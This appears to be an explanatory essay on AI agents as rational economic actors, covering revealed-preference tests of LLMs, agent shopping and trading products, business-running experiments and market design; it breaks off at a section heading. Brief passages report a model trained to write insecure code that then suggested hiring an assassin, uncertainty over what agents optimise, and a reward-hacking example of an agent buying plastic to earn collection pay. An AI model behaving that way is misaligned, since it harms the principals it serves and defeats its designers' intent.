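# Machina economicus: AI agents as full participants in markets, and the effect on resource allocation and economic prediction

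## What is machina economicus?

Machina economicus is an artificial agent built to approach the rational actor of economic theory. The computer scientists David Parkes of Harvard and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan introduced the name in a July 2015 article in *Science*. The name plays on homo economicus, or economic man, the imaginary person in many economic models who knows what he wants and always picks the best available way to get it. The idea has become more practical since then because AI agents, software systems that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves, can now shop and negotiate, though imperfectly.

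### The rational actor

Homo economicus has preferences, beliefs and a rule for choosing. His preferences are consistent: if he prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, he also prefers tea to water. Economists express them as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number u, with higher numbers for outcomes he likes better. His beliefs are probabilities. The rule is to take the action a with the highest expected utility:

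EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

Here s runs over the possible states of the world, and p(s) is the probability of each. Suppose someone offers him a used machine for 100 that will turn out to be worth 150 with probability 0.6 and 50 with probability 0.4. If he cares only about the average amount of money he ends up with, he values the machine at 110 and buys it. He need not be selfish, since his utility can depend on how his children are doing, but many models also assume that he is.

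The name began as a jibe in 1883, when the economist Charles Stanton Devas accused John Stuart Mill of studying only "the dollar-hunting animal". Experiments have since produced plenty of evidence for the critics. In the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze first ran in 1982, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should therefore accept any positive offer, but people often reject low ones.

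Economists kept the model anyway, mostly because it lets them deduce what happens when prices, taxes or rules change. *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (Friedman, 1953) gives the best-known defence. We can predict an expert billiard player's shots well by assuming that he calculates the geometry in his head, even though he doesn't. In the same way, Friedman argued, firms behave as if they were maximising their expected returns because, whatever their managers think they are doing, firms that stray too far from this lose money and eventually close.

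Friedman held that a theory must specify where it works and where it fails, a condition his readers sometimes forget. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum, for example, works for a compact ball dropped a moderate distance but fails for a feather. The useful question about homo economicus is likewise where the model works well enough.

### Parkes and Wellman's argument

AI researchers commonly aim to build agents whose actions serve their goals, given their beliefs about the world. This is roughly the definition of homo economicus, so Parkes and Wellman concluded that AI researchers were trying to build the actor that economists had only assumed. In an interview with Burrows (2015), in *How artificial intelligence is changing economic theory*, Parkes said that AI and economics already had "a shared language of utility, probability, and reasoning about others". If researchers succeed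 in building such agents, economic theory might describe machines better than it describes people, and market rules that are too demanding for people might suit software.

They had two reservations. The first was that perfect rationality can require too much computation. An agent may have to choose a bundle of goods whose values depend on one another, such as a flight and a hotel. With 30 goods on offer there are 2³⁰ possible bundles, a little over a billion, and each additional good doubles the number. Shortcuts help in many cases, but for some problems no known method finds the best answer in a reasonable time, and faster hardware helps only a little. Parkes gave Burrows the example of poker. Researchers had just effectively solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player version with fixed bet sizes, so that a program could play it with something like perfect rationality. That took decades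 of work on one restricted game, and Parkes thought perfect rationality would almost surely stay out of reach in most complex settings.

The other reservation is that how well the abstraction fits is an empirical question. Parkes and Wellman supposed only that AI systems might come close enough to rationality for it to be useful to think of them as rational. An agent could meet that standard when buying electricity but not when buying a house. Parkes said in Harvard Magazine's *Rationality and Robots* that AI may depart from rationality "in its own ways, differently from people", and he thought machina economicus might therefore need its own economic theories. Later work has taken up this idea. *Machina Economicus* (Hou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) treats machines as a new species of economic agent and applies the term to households with solar panels and electric cars, whose software would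 both buy and sell power. It warns that independent systems, each learning to serve itself, could settle into patterns that are bad for the grid as a whole.

The poker program's designers wrote down its goal exactly. Unlike in 2015, many agents now run on large language models (LLMs), which developers first train to predict text and then adjust in several further rounds, and nobody writes down the resulting goals in full. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) accept that AI systems are optimisers and to that extent fit standard economic models, but add that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They compare the problem to an employment contract, which can never list everything the employer wants. In one example of the problem, Betley and colleagues trained a model to slip security flaws into computer code. When a user later complained about a spouse, the model also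 suggested hiring an assassin.

Economists can test part of how well this abstraction fits today's LLMs without looking inside the model. They offer a chooser a budget and a set of prices, record what it buys, and repeat with other budgets and prices. If it picks bundle A when it could have afforded B, and later picks B when A would have cost less, no fixed set of preferences can explain both choices. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that appear only across longer chains of choices. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function could have produced it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the current tests on LLMs to this result.

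Chen and colleagues ran such a test on GPT-3.5 in 2023, with budgets covering risk, time, social preferences and food. On an index where 1 means perfect consistency, the model averaged above 0.997 in all four, better than human subjects in comparable experiments. A score of 0.997 means roughly that the contradictions would disappear if one ignored differences of 0.3 per cent of the budget. This resembles the consistency expected of homo economicus, but the tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out, and a high score is easier to get when there are so few opportunities for inconsistency. It also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model a role, such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert", made its choices substantially less consistent. This matters because people who deploy agents routinely give them roles.

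In the ultimatum game the instructions matter even more. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reviews studies in which LLMs often reject low offers, as people do, unless the experimenter tells them to act as pure maximisers. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence about the agents of December 2026. The dependence on wording is probably the more lasting finding, since the survey of reinforcement learning also reports that results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the kind of choice.

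Consistency is only part of what a buyer wants from an agent. Homo economicus pursues his own preferences, whereas a purchasing agent is supposed to pursue those of its principal, the person or firm it acts for. GARP tests only whether choices are consistent, so an agent that reliably buys the wrong thing for its principal still passes.

### Agents, advisers and simulated people

Machina economicus is a kind of AI system that acts in markets. The phrase "AI in markets" also covers systems that do quite different jobs. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe AI agents as autonomous systems that perceive, reason and act for human principals. They imagine these agents sending and receiving money and dealing with each other as well as with people. Such an agent might collect quotes from twenty plumbers, haggle with three and book one.

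An AI tool that advises a human leaves the final decision to the human. It might help someone rewrite a job application or judge whether a house is overpriced, and Shahidi and colleagues cite evidence that help with application essays can significantly raise the chance of being hired. This matters for economic theory because the person's habits and moods still shape market outcomes. The distinction blurs in practice, since the tool is effectively the buyer if a user accepts every recommendation without reading it.

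The third use is in research rather than trading. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) use LLMs in place of human subjects and call the simulated person homo silicus. They reason that the models have learned from vast amounts of text in which people discuss what to buy and how to bargain, and that developers have tuned them to respond much as a person would. An economist can therefore give the model some money, a political outlook and a situation, and see what it does.

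In one experiment, Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is fair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm, a question Kahneman and colleagues had put to Canadians in the 1980s. About 82 per cent of the Canadians thought the increase unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 political identities from socialist to libertarian, tested new prices of $16, $20, $40 and $100, and collected 100 answers for each combination. With left-leaning identities, GPT-4 always called the $20 price unfair or very unfair. With conservative and libertarian identities, it objected less. It generally judged larger increases more unfair. The researchers treat such results as cheap pilot studies that still need to be checked on real people.

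These simulations should not be read as evidence about an economy of AI agents, because a good homo silicus reproduces human bias. In another experiment, some models strongly favoured whichever budget option the question presented as the status quo, just as people do. This bias makes a simulated person more realistic, but it would be a defect in an agent choosing an insurance policy. The same model can also fill either role, and its choices change with its instructions. Horton and colleagues' simulated subjects picked equal payoffs when told to care only about equality, and took the most for themselves when told to be self-interested. With no instruction, some models maximised the total payoff and others tended to be selfish.

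*AI Agent Economics (2026)* studies the behaviour of AI agents for its own sake, whether or not humans would act the same way. In its experiments, agents had limited resources and needed energy to keep running. They received no explicit economic instructions, but they began to produce, exchange and offer support. Much earlier work instead scored AI agents in games designed for humans and treated their play as an approximation of human strategy.

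### Measuring how well a market allocates

Judging whether such agents would improve an economy requires a measure. For a single market, the usual measure is allocative efficiency, which *Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003) defines as the actual gains from trade divided by the potential gains. The gain from a trade, or surplus, is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost.

Suppose three buyers each want one unit of a good and value it at 10, 8 and 5, and three sellers can each supply one unit at a cost of 3, 6 and 9. The best outcome is for the buyers at 10 and 8 to buy from the sellers at 3 and 6, which gives a surplus of (10 + 8) − (3 + 6) = 9. A third trade would reduce the surplus, because the remaining buyer values the good at 5 and the remaining seller's cost is 9. Any single price between 6 and 8 produces the best outcome. At 7, for example, only those two buyers and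 those two sellers want to trade.

Now suppose the traders meet at random. The buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9 at a price of 9.50, and the buyer at 8 trades with the seller at 3. The surplus is 1 + 5 = 6, which is 67 per cent of the maximum. Both deals are voluntary and profitable, and the two remaining traders, a buyer at 5 and a seller at 6, cannot agree on a price. The loss arises because a seller with a cost of 9 has replaced one who could have made the same good for 6.

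Gode and Sunder distinguish this kind of loss from the more obvious kind, where two people fail to make a deal that would have benefited both. They note that resale can repair it. If the seller at 9 bought a unit from the seller at 6 for 7 and resold it, the two sellers would recover the lost 3 and split it between them. Given enough time, resale brings efficiency to 100 per cent, but it is often impractical for services, perishable goods, or markets where each transaction is costly.

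The measure does not show who gets the gains. At a price of 6, buyers get 6 of the total gain of 9 and sellers get 3. At a price of 8, buyers get 2 and sellers get 7. Both outcomes are fully efficient. "Value" here also means willingness to pay, so something a rich person wants on a whim can count for more than something a poor person needs.

### The two jobs of a price

At a price of 7, each trader in the example only has to compare the price with his own value or cost, without knowing anyone else's. Hayek (1945) made this point in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, using the example of tin. When a mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises, and thousands of firms use less tin or switch to substitutes. Most never learn the cause, and Hayek thought it significant that they do not need to. The relevant knowledge is scattered among people who could never pass all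 of it to a central planner, and much of it, such as which machine is idle this week, never gets into statistics.

*Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge* therefore describes a price as both a message about scarcity and a motivation to adjust to it. The price of tin conveys information and also steers resources, because it gives people a financial incentive to adjust. Dow and Gorton's *Stock Market Efficiency and Economic Efficiency* observes that a share price may contain a great deal of information without directly steering resources. When one investor sells existing shares to another, the company receives no money, and its managers decide for themselves how much to invest.

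AI agents could disturb both jobs at once. Suppose the third buyer in the example, who values the good at 5, uses an agent that wrongly puts his value at 9. The agent outbids the buyer at 8, and the price settles between 8 and 9. The market is perfectly efficient by the values the agents report, but by people's true values the surplus is (10 + 5) − (3 + 6) = 6, again 67 per cent of the maximum, and the higher price signals a scarcity that does not exist. Hadfield and Koh point out that such mistakes would not distort prices if markets were large and the errors were independent and averaged out to zero. They would not average out if many agents shared a bias, for instance towards one marketplace.

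An economy in which machines do much of the trading raises the questions of whether goods, labour and capital would reach better uses than they do when people make the deals, and whether the economy would become easier to predict, either for its participants or for an outside economist. Better allocation would not necessarily make the economy easier to predict. For example, the price of tin is useful to manufacturers because it changes when a mine closes, even if no one foresaw the closure.

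## What would full participation in markets involve, and how much of it exists?

Under full participation, AI agents act on all sides of markets, commit money without a person approving each deal, and decide where capital goes. Little of this exists as of December 2026. Agents that prepare a purchase and wait for approval are an ordinary consumer product. Agents that trade within a budget are available but handle very little money, and agents that run businesses are still experiments. No agent appears to decide on its own which ventures get capital.

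### From advice to capital

Suppose the owner of a bakery starts using an AI agent. At first it recommends a flour supplier and she places the order herself. Later it fills in the order, shows her the total and pays once she approves. Then she gives it £500 a month, and it buys flour without asking whenever it judges the price right. If that goes well, she might let it run the bakery, setting prices, choosing what to bake and signing contracts. In the last step, an agent at a bank or investment fund decides whether this bakery or another business gets the money for a new oven.

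A user's financial risk grows as she gives an agent more authority. If she approves every order, she loses money only on the mistakes she misses. If she gives the agent a budget to spend on its own, she can lose the whole budget. An agent that signs contracts for a business can lose more than the cash it holds, because it can take on debt.

### Identity, payment and responsibility

An AI agent that only gives advice needs only information, but once it places orders, the seller wants to know who will pay and whom to sue if they don't. Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity had to be invented for people too. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames as early as the fourth century BCE, partly to collect taxes, and firms today must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts. Hadfield and Koh found no comparable system for AI agents at the end of 2025.

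*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, describes a system in which each agent would have a permanent digital identifier and a collection of signed credentials. For example, a marketplace might sign a statement that a selling agent had completed 500 orders. The seller would store the statement, and a buyer's agent could check the signature before placing an order. The signature proves only who made the statement, so the buyer would still have to trust the marketplace.

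Online card payments are usually designed for a person at the checkout. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, instead uses signed instructions called mandates. A user who is present signs the exact basket and price, while one who is away signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price, so that the bank has evidence of what the user authorised. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published another standard that month for purchases inside ChatGPT. *Robinhood Launches AI Agent Accounts for Automated Trading and Payments* (Kirui, 2026) reports that Mastercard and the bank Santander have also tested a complete payment by an AI agent. Payment is probably the easiest requirement to meet, because the banks and card networks already exist.

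Legal responsibility is harder to assign, and Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to do it. The law could require every agent to be registered to a person or company that answers for everything the agent does. But courts seldom hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent, and a principal normally answers only for acts within the agent's authority. The limits of that authority are hard to define when the instruction is "go make $1 million". Alternatively, the law could treat the agent as a legal person, as it does a corporation, so that others could sue it in its own name. This would help an injured party only if the agent had assets that a court could seize.

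### Buying, and who may enter the shop

An agent also has to find trading partners. In *The Agentic Economy* (2025), Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues describe markets in which an assistant agent acts for the consumer and a service agent acts for the business. The agents could discuss details that website forms don't cover, such as whether a hotel will accept a late arrival with two dogs. The researchers expect the main economic effect to come from this easier communication between consumers and businesses.

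Even when the technology lets agents hold such a conversation, whether any assistant may approach any business depends on who controls access. Rothschild and colleagues contrast an open network, where a new hotel can reach every traveller's agent, with walled gardens, where a platform decides which agents get in and which businesses they can deal with.

Meta's personal agent, Muse, can buy things for its user, but only with the user's approval. Meta released it to adults in the United States on 8 September 2026. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse can search for products, go through the checkout and pay through Stripe's Link service after the user approves the total. When Meta brought Muse to the UK in November, the company said that the agent must ask before every purchase, including at shops where the user has linked an account and stored a card,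 according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Two weeks after its US release, Muse was the top app in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. An analyst in CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* said he still wouldn't call it a tipping point, and downloads don't show how many people use Muse to buy things.

Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant on 20 September. It had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant entirely, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (The News International, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Meta had given it no notice, that Muse did not identify itself when browsing, and that Muse seemed to capture customers' login details. Meta had said that Muse cannot see secure login details or card information.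 Amazon may well be concerned about security, but it also has its own AI shopper and a commercial reason to keep its customers away from Meta's. It plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents as well, according to *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot).

Other sellers cooperate with Muse. Kitson (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users*, that Muse would soon be able to place orders at online stores that use Shopify's software. Walmart cooperates too, but it decides which of its products Muse can choose from, and neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks them (Manic, 2026, *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*).

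This limits what even a perfectly rational buyer could achieve by comparing offers. If a platform leaves a low-cost seller off its list, a high-cost one may take its place, which wastes part of the gains from trade, as in the earlier three-seller example.

Many consumers are also reluctant to let agents shop for them. Sataua cites a Vogue Business survey in which 31 per cent of respondents said they would outsource shopping to an AI agent that understood their taste, and 72 per cent said they would not share their card details. The survey probably understates the demand for agents that buy dull things such as printer ink, which people who enjoy choosing clothes may be more willing to delegate. Markets with agents on both sides have so far appeared mainly in experiments, such as Microsoft's simulated Magentic Marketplace and Anthropic's Project Deal.

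### Trading within a budget

Financial software has committed money for decades without a person approving each deal. High-frequency trading programs, which belong to specialist firms, buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. Tomašev and colleagues describe these programs as far simpler than the AI agents they have in mind. In 2026 ordinary investors got access to general-purpose agents that take instructions in plain English.

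On 27 May the American brokerage Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to its trading platform. The customer opens a separate account, and the agent can use only the money in it. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) gives the example of telling the agent to build a diversified portfolio from scratch. The agents can trade shares and make credit card purchases without the customer approving each transaction, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. This is the step in the bakery example where the owner hands over £500 a month.

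The May version suited technical users. At the end of September, Robinhood offered built-in agents, running on OpenAI or Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes instructions ranging from "Buy $200 of Ford stock" to a "Loop", which can check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold. Customers can cap the size of trades. They can also require the agent to ask before each trade, so that it only executes orders they have approved.

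Robinhood told Roberts that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents through the technical version, and that agents were transacting on its platform nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 transactions a day for each of those customers. The company did not define a transaction, and the figure probably includes requests for prices and other data as well as trades.

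The amount of money is a better guide. According to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of Robinhood's results call in late October, the company said that customers held over $250 million in agent accounts, out of nearly $400 billion on the platform. This is about 0.06 per cent. The accounts were only five months old and the company said adoption was accelerating, but agents with so little money are unlikely to have had much effect on share prices.

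It is unclear who would be liable if an agent made a disastrous trade. According to Roberts, Robinhood says that hosting agents is not financial advice and likens acting on their suggestions to asking the internet or a friend. The comparison is weaker for an agent that places the order itself, since a friend who recommends shares does not normally buy them for you. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that in July lawmakers were already questioning the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, about investor protection.

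### Running a business

Anthropic tried the next step in spring 2025 with the testing company Andon Labs. In Project Vend, its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people restocked the shelves. It sold some goods below cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and lost money. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that newer models with better tools had mostly stopped the losses. The shop was a forgiving test because its customers worked for Anthropic, and all of these models are well behind those of December 2026.

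If agents could run businesses well, they might change the size of firms. Hadfield and Koh return to an old question in economics: why doesn't one giant firm produce everything? The usual explanations involve human limits, such as managers being unable to learn everything their staff know and having to supervise people who would often rather be doing something else. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and a designer could in theory give them no wish to shirk. Costs may also fall as a firm grows, because its agents' work produces data for training them further, and the firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others.

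In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, firms can merge to combine their capabilities or split to divide them. As the cost of organising a large firm falls, the economy in the model changes suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

AI agents wouldn't necessarily make firms larger. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as making it in the market. Agents could lower both costs, and firms would grow only if the internal cost fell further. If an agent can find an outside accountant, agree terms and check the work in a minute, a small bakery has less reason to join a chain. It is also optimistic to assume that agents won't shirk, since Hadfield and Koh themselves warn that nobody can be sure what these systems are optimising. If a firm makes a thousand copies of an agent, every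 copy will have the same faults.

Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may need something like an occupational licence before they work in fields such as law or finance. Regulators would have to judge models whose data and training methods are trade secrets. A car regulator can test the finished car, but Hadfield and Koh argue that testing an AI model's outputs is not enough. The rules on what firms may keep confidential might therefore have to change.

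### Allocating capital

Hedge funds use generative AI, but the best-known evidence concerns people who use it to help them make decisions. In *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2024), Sheng, Sun and colleagues found that hedge funds' use of it rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. They estimate that funds that adopted it earned abnormal returns 2 to 4 per cent a year higher than funds that did not. An abnormal return is the return beyond what an investor would normally get for taking the same risks.

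The estimate comes from a difference-in-differences comparison. If adopters' returns rose from 1 to 5 per cent while other funds' rose from 1 to 2, the estimated effect would be (5 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 3 percentage points. This removes any lasting advantage the adopters had from the start, but not the effect of other changes that happened at the same time as adoption. The funds chose whether to adopt, and Sheng and colleagues trace the gains partly to funds with AI talent, so a fund that hired strong data scientists in 2023 might have improved without ChatGPT. The result is suggestive evidence that the tools helped.

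A fund's success in beating the market is weaker evidence that capital went to better uses. When one fund beats the market, other investors must do worse than the market, at least before costs. A fund can earn more by reading company reports faster than its rivals, even if no additional factory gets built as a result.

AI models have also invested real money on their own in small tests. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six LLMs $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. After a little over two weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22 per cent and a DeepSeek model had made a small profit. The other four had lost money, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost more than 60 per cent. A single short contest with borrowed money and volatile assets cannot separate skill from luck, and all six models are now old.

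Trading of this kind also gives companies no new money, which comes from lenders and from investors in new ventures. Automated credit scoring already decides many small consumer loans, but the software applies a policy set by the lender. This is far from an agent doing the work of a bank's credit committee.

### Designing an economy for agents

Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by origin and permeability. An intentional economy is designed, while an emergent one grows out of many separate decisions. The more permeable an agent economy is, the more it and the human economy affect each other. A sealed simulation for testing agents would be intentional and impermeable. They expect an emergent and highly permeable economy by default. Muse and Robinhood's agents fit that description, since nobody planned the arrangements described so far and these agents spend dollars in the same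 markets as everyone else. Robinhood's separate accounts limit what a customer can lose, but they do not insulate the stock market from the agents' trades.

Tomašev and colleagues worry that a crisis among agents could spread to people. One remedy they consider is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. They accept that sealing off the agent economy completely would make it useless. They also note that no single company can set how permeable the boundary is. For example, a broker that kept its agents out of the main market might lose its customers to one that didn't.

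Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving every user the same amount of a separate agent currency. Agents would then bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets or priority in a queue. The proposal resembles a thought experiment by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which shipwreck survivors divide an island's resources by auction, each starting with the same number of clamshells to bid with.

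The outcome should pass what Dworkin called the envy test, meaning that nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits. Ana's agent buys an hour of fast computing for 70, leaving her 30 credits, and Ben's buys access to a dataset for 40, leaving him 60. The result passes if Ana prefers the computing and 30 credits to the dataset and 60 credits, and Ben does not. Because the budgets are equal, nobody can outbid the others simply by being richer, as they could in an ordinary market.

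Even with equal budgets, some people would be at a disadvantage. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of what it wins, and that people without agents would have no say. Someone could also claim several budgets by inventing false identities, so the system would have to check that each account belongs to a different human being, and they mention iris scans as one way to do this.

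Their "mission economies" adapt an idea from the economist Mariana Mazzucato, using markets of AI agents to pursue public goals such as reducing plastic pollution. A public process would choose the goal, and agents would earn currency for contributing to it. If one agent hired a second to analyse data and the second bought a forecast from a third, the credit would pass back along the chain. In principle, this would reward useful specialists even if no central planner had heard of them.

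Tomašev and colleagues concede that mission policies have not yet produced results in many of the areas where people have proposed them. Critics say that such policies oversimplify problems, favour chosen industries and can damage other goals, for instance by holding back growth in poorer countries for the sake of the environment. Agents add the risk of reward hacking, where a system earns the reward without doing what its designers wanted. For example, an agent paid per tonne of plastic collected might buy new plastic and have someone collect it, because that is the cheapest option.

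## Why might AI agents allocate resources better than people do?

Economists and computer scientists give two main reasons to expect AI agents to allocate resources better than people do. Agents could make trades easier to arrange, so that more worthwhile trades happen. They could also follow market rules that work well in theory but confuse people. Both arguments hold only if an agent has accurate information about what its principal wants and other people's responses don't cancel the benefit.

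### Cheaper trades

Suppose someone has an old loom in her attic that she values at 5, and a weaver in another city would value it at 20. A sale would create a surplus of 15. If finding each other and agreeing on terms would take effort worth 20, the sale isn't worthwhile. If their AI agents can arrange it for 1, they gain 14 between them.

Economists call these expenses transaction costs: the costs of finding a partner, comparing offers, bargaining and enforcing a deal. Coase's explanation of firm size depends on them, and Shahidi and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

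- People miss worthwhile trades because arranging them costs too much.
- Much of that cost is human time.
- AI agents can do the same work for far less.
- An agent knows what its principal wants and pursues it.
- The savings last when everyone else uses agents too.

Nearly all economists would accept that transaction costs prevent some trades and that much of the cost is human time. AI agents are getting cheaper and better at the work that takes up this time. The serious objections are that an agent may not serve its principal and that the savings may not last once agents are widely used.

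Agents could also improve trades that already happen. Many people choose a phone contract that doesn't suit how they use their phone, and the phone company profits from the mistake. An agent could check a year of bills before choosing. Shahidi and colleagues add that agents can bargain for longer because their time costs little. In January 2026, an agent could start negotiating with dozens of landlords at once for a summer 2027 rental. But if the landlords' agents can bargain for just as long, much of the extra haggling may only move money from one side to the other.

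### Who wants agents, and who owns them

People will use an AI agent to buy something, such as a gas grill, if it chooses better than they would or saves them enough effort. Someone may sensibly accept a slightly worse insurance policy to save an evening of reading, so growing use of agents would not by itself show that people were making better purchases. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt AI agents first where they already hire human agents or rely on matching platforms, as in housing and job search.

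Some suppliers of AI agents, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train their own models, while others adapt those models to particular jobs. An estate agent can charge a percentage of the sale partly because good ones are scarce. But software costs almost nothing to copy, so Shahidi and colleagues think many AI agents may be free to use and funded by advertising. That would give suppliers a reason to serve advertisers as well as users.

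Shahidi and colleagues divide agents into "bring-your-own" and "bowling-shoe" agents, after the shoes that bowling alleys lend to customers. A bring-your-own agent carries its user's preferences from shop to shop, but a shop can slow it down or shut it out, as Amazon did with Meta's Muse. A bowling-shoe agent belongs to the platform. It is easy to use and can draw on the platform's data, but it may steer customers towards the products that earn the platform the most, or never search other platforms. Even a bring-your-own agent is only partly independent, because most people will get one from another large company rather than build their own.

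In *Guiding the AI disruption to the Good Place*, Lara and Rothschild expect that, by default, companies that already have many users will have the advantage. These companies gain from keeping control, while an open system would require difficult coordination among firms and governments. Searching could then take very little effort but still cover a limited range of options.

### Rules that reward honesty

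Even when finding a trading partner takes no time or money, people can lose a good trade by bluffing. A buyer who would pay 20 may insist that 12 is her limit and lose a deal with a seller whose cost is 15. Mechanism design is the theory of writing market rules that lead self-interested participants to a desired outcome, often by making honesty their best strategy.

*Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents* (Varian, 1995) explains that an ordinary sealed-bid auction, where the winner pays their own bid, can give the item to the person who values it less. Suppose one bidder values the item at 2 and a rival values it at 1. If the first bidder wrongly thinks the rival's value is only 0.5, he bids just above 0.5, and the rival can win by bidding 0.6.

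In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10. If the highest rival bid is 7, any bid above 7 wins and costs her 7, so she gains nothing by bidding less than 10. If the highest rival bid is 12, she can win only by paying 12, more than the item is worth to her. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does, so bidding 10 is best whatever the others do.

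Varian shows how to extend this to several items by charging each winner the value that the others lose because it takes part. Suppose a seller has three identical units. Ana values her first, second and third units at 10, 8 and 5, and Ben values his at 9, 7 and 6. The best division gives two to Ana and one to Ben, for a total value of 27. Without Ana, Ben would get all three units, worth 22 to him, but with her he gets one, worth 9. Ana therefore pays 13, and by the same reasoning Ben pays 5. This rule also makes reporting true values the best strategy, but each participant has to report a value for every quantity or bundle it might receive, which is tedious for a person and much easier for software.

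The revelation principle explains why designers pay so much attention to honest reporting. If a set of rules produces a certain outcome when everyone plays their best strategy, another set produces the same outcome when everyone reports their preferences truthfully. Suppose Ana's best strategy under the old rules is to bid 60 per cent of her value. Under the new rules she tells the organiser her value, and the organiser bids 60 per cent of it for her. Lying to the organiser can't help her, because it would only change her bid, and 60 per cent of her value was already her best bid. The principle doesn't account for how much computing the new rules need, and it assumes that the organiser keeps its word.

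Varian suggested that game theory's assumption of "hyper-rational" players, which critics often say doesn't fit people, may suit software agents, since they presumably have much more computing power. Parkes and Wellman took up the point twenty years later. People often misunderstand rules that reward honesty, and experimental subjects regularly bid too much in second-price auctions, whereas a designer can program software to bid the true value. Agents built on LLMs may not report truthfully, and experimenters have begun to test whether they do.

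Bad market rules also do more harm when participants are more rational. Varian describes how the Australian government auctioned satellite television licences in 1993. Ucom won one with a bid of A$212 million, then defaulted. It had also made the next-highest bid, and defaulted on that too. After several more defaults, it paid A$117 million for the licence. Capable AI agents would probably find such loopholes faster than people would.

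### Search advertising

Search advertising is a real market in which software has placed bids and the rules have changed. The company that became Overture began auctioning places beside search results in the late 1990s, and each advertiser paid its own bid whenever someone clicked its ad. The cheapest way to hold the top place was to bid one cent more than the next advertiser, so advertisers used software to keep adjusting their bids.

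Suppose one advertiser will pay up to 80 cents a click and another up to 60. Their programs outbid each other a cent at a time until the first bids 61 cents. The second won't go higher, so it drops to the lowest bid that keeps it in second place, say 10 cents. The first then cuts its bid to 11 cents, the second bids 12, and the bids start climbing again. During each climb, the advertiser that values clicks less holds the top place about half the time. *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions* documents this "sawtooth" pattern, including an example from 18 July 2002, and suggests that Overture might have earned more without it.

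In 2002 Google adopted a rule under which each advertiser pays roughly the bid of the advertiser ranked just below it. Lowering a bid by a cent no longer saves the advertiser money, which removes the main cause of the cycles. However, *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) showed that bidding one's true value is generally not an equilibrium under this rule.

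For example, suppose an advertiser values a click at $1 and has two rivals, who bid 80 and 20 cents. The top place brings 100 clicks an hour and the second place 80. If the advertiser honestly bids the full $1, it pays 80 cents a click for the top place and gains $20 an hour. If it bids 50 cents, it pays 20 cents a click for the second place and gains $64 an hour.

This case supports a modest version of the argument from market design. Software made the market less stable under the old rule, and a better rule helped, although honest bidding was still not optimal. Second-price rules are also not used everywhere. Google moved its display advertising exchange to first-price auctions in 2019.

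Search engines now also offer proxy bidding, where an advertiser states a budget and a goal and the search engine's software places the bids. The software resembles the organiser in the revelation principle, who asks for Ana's value and bids for her. But the search engine also collects the money, so the advertiser has to trust it.

### A mediator for the prisoner's dilemma

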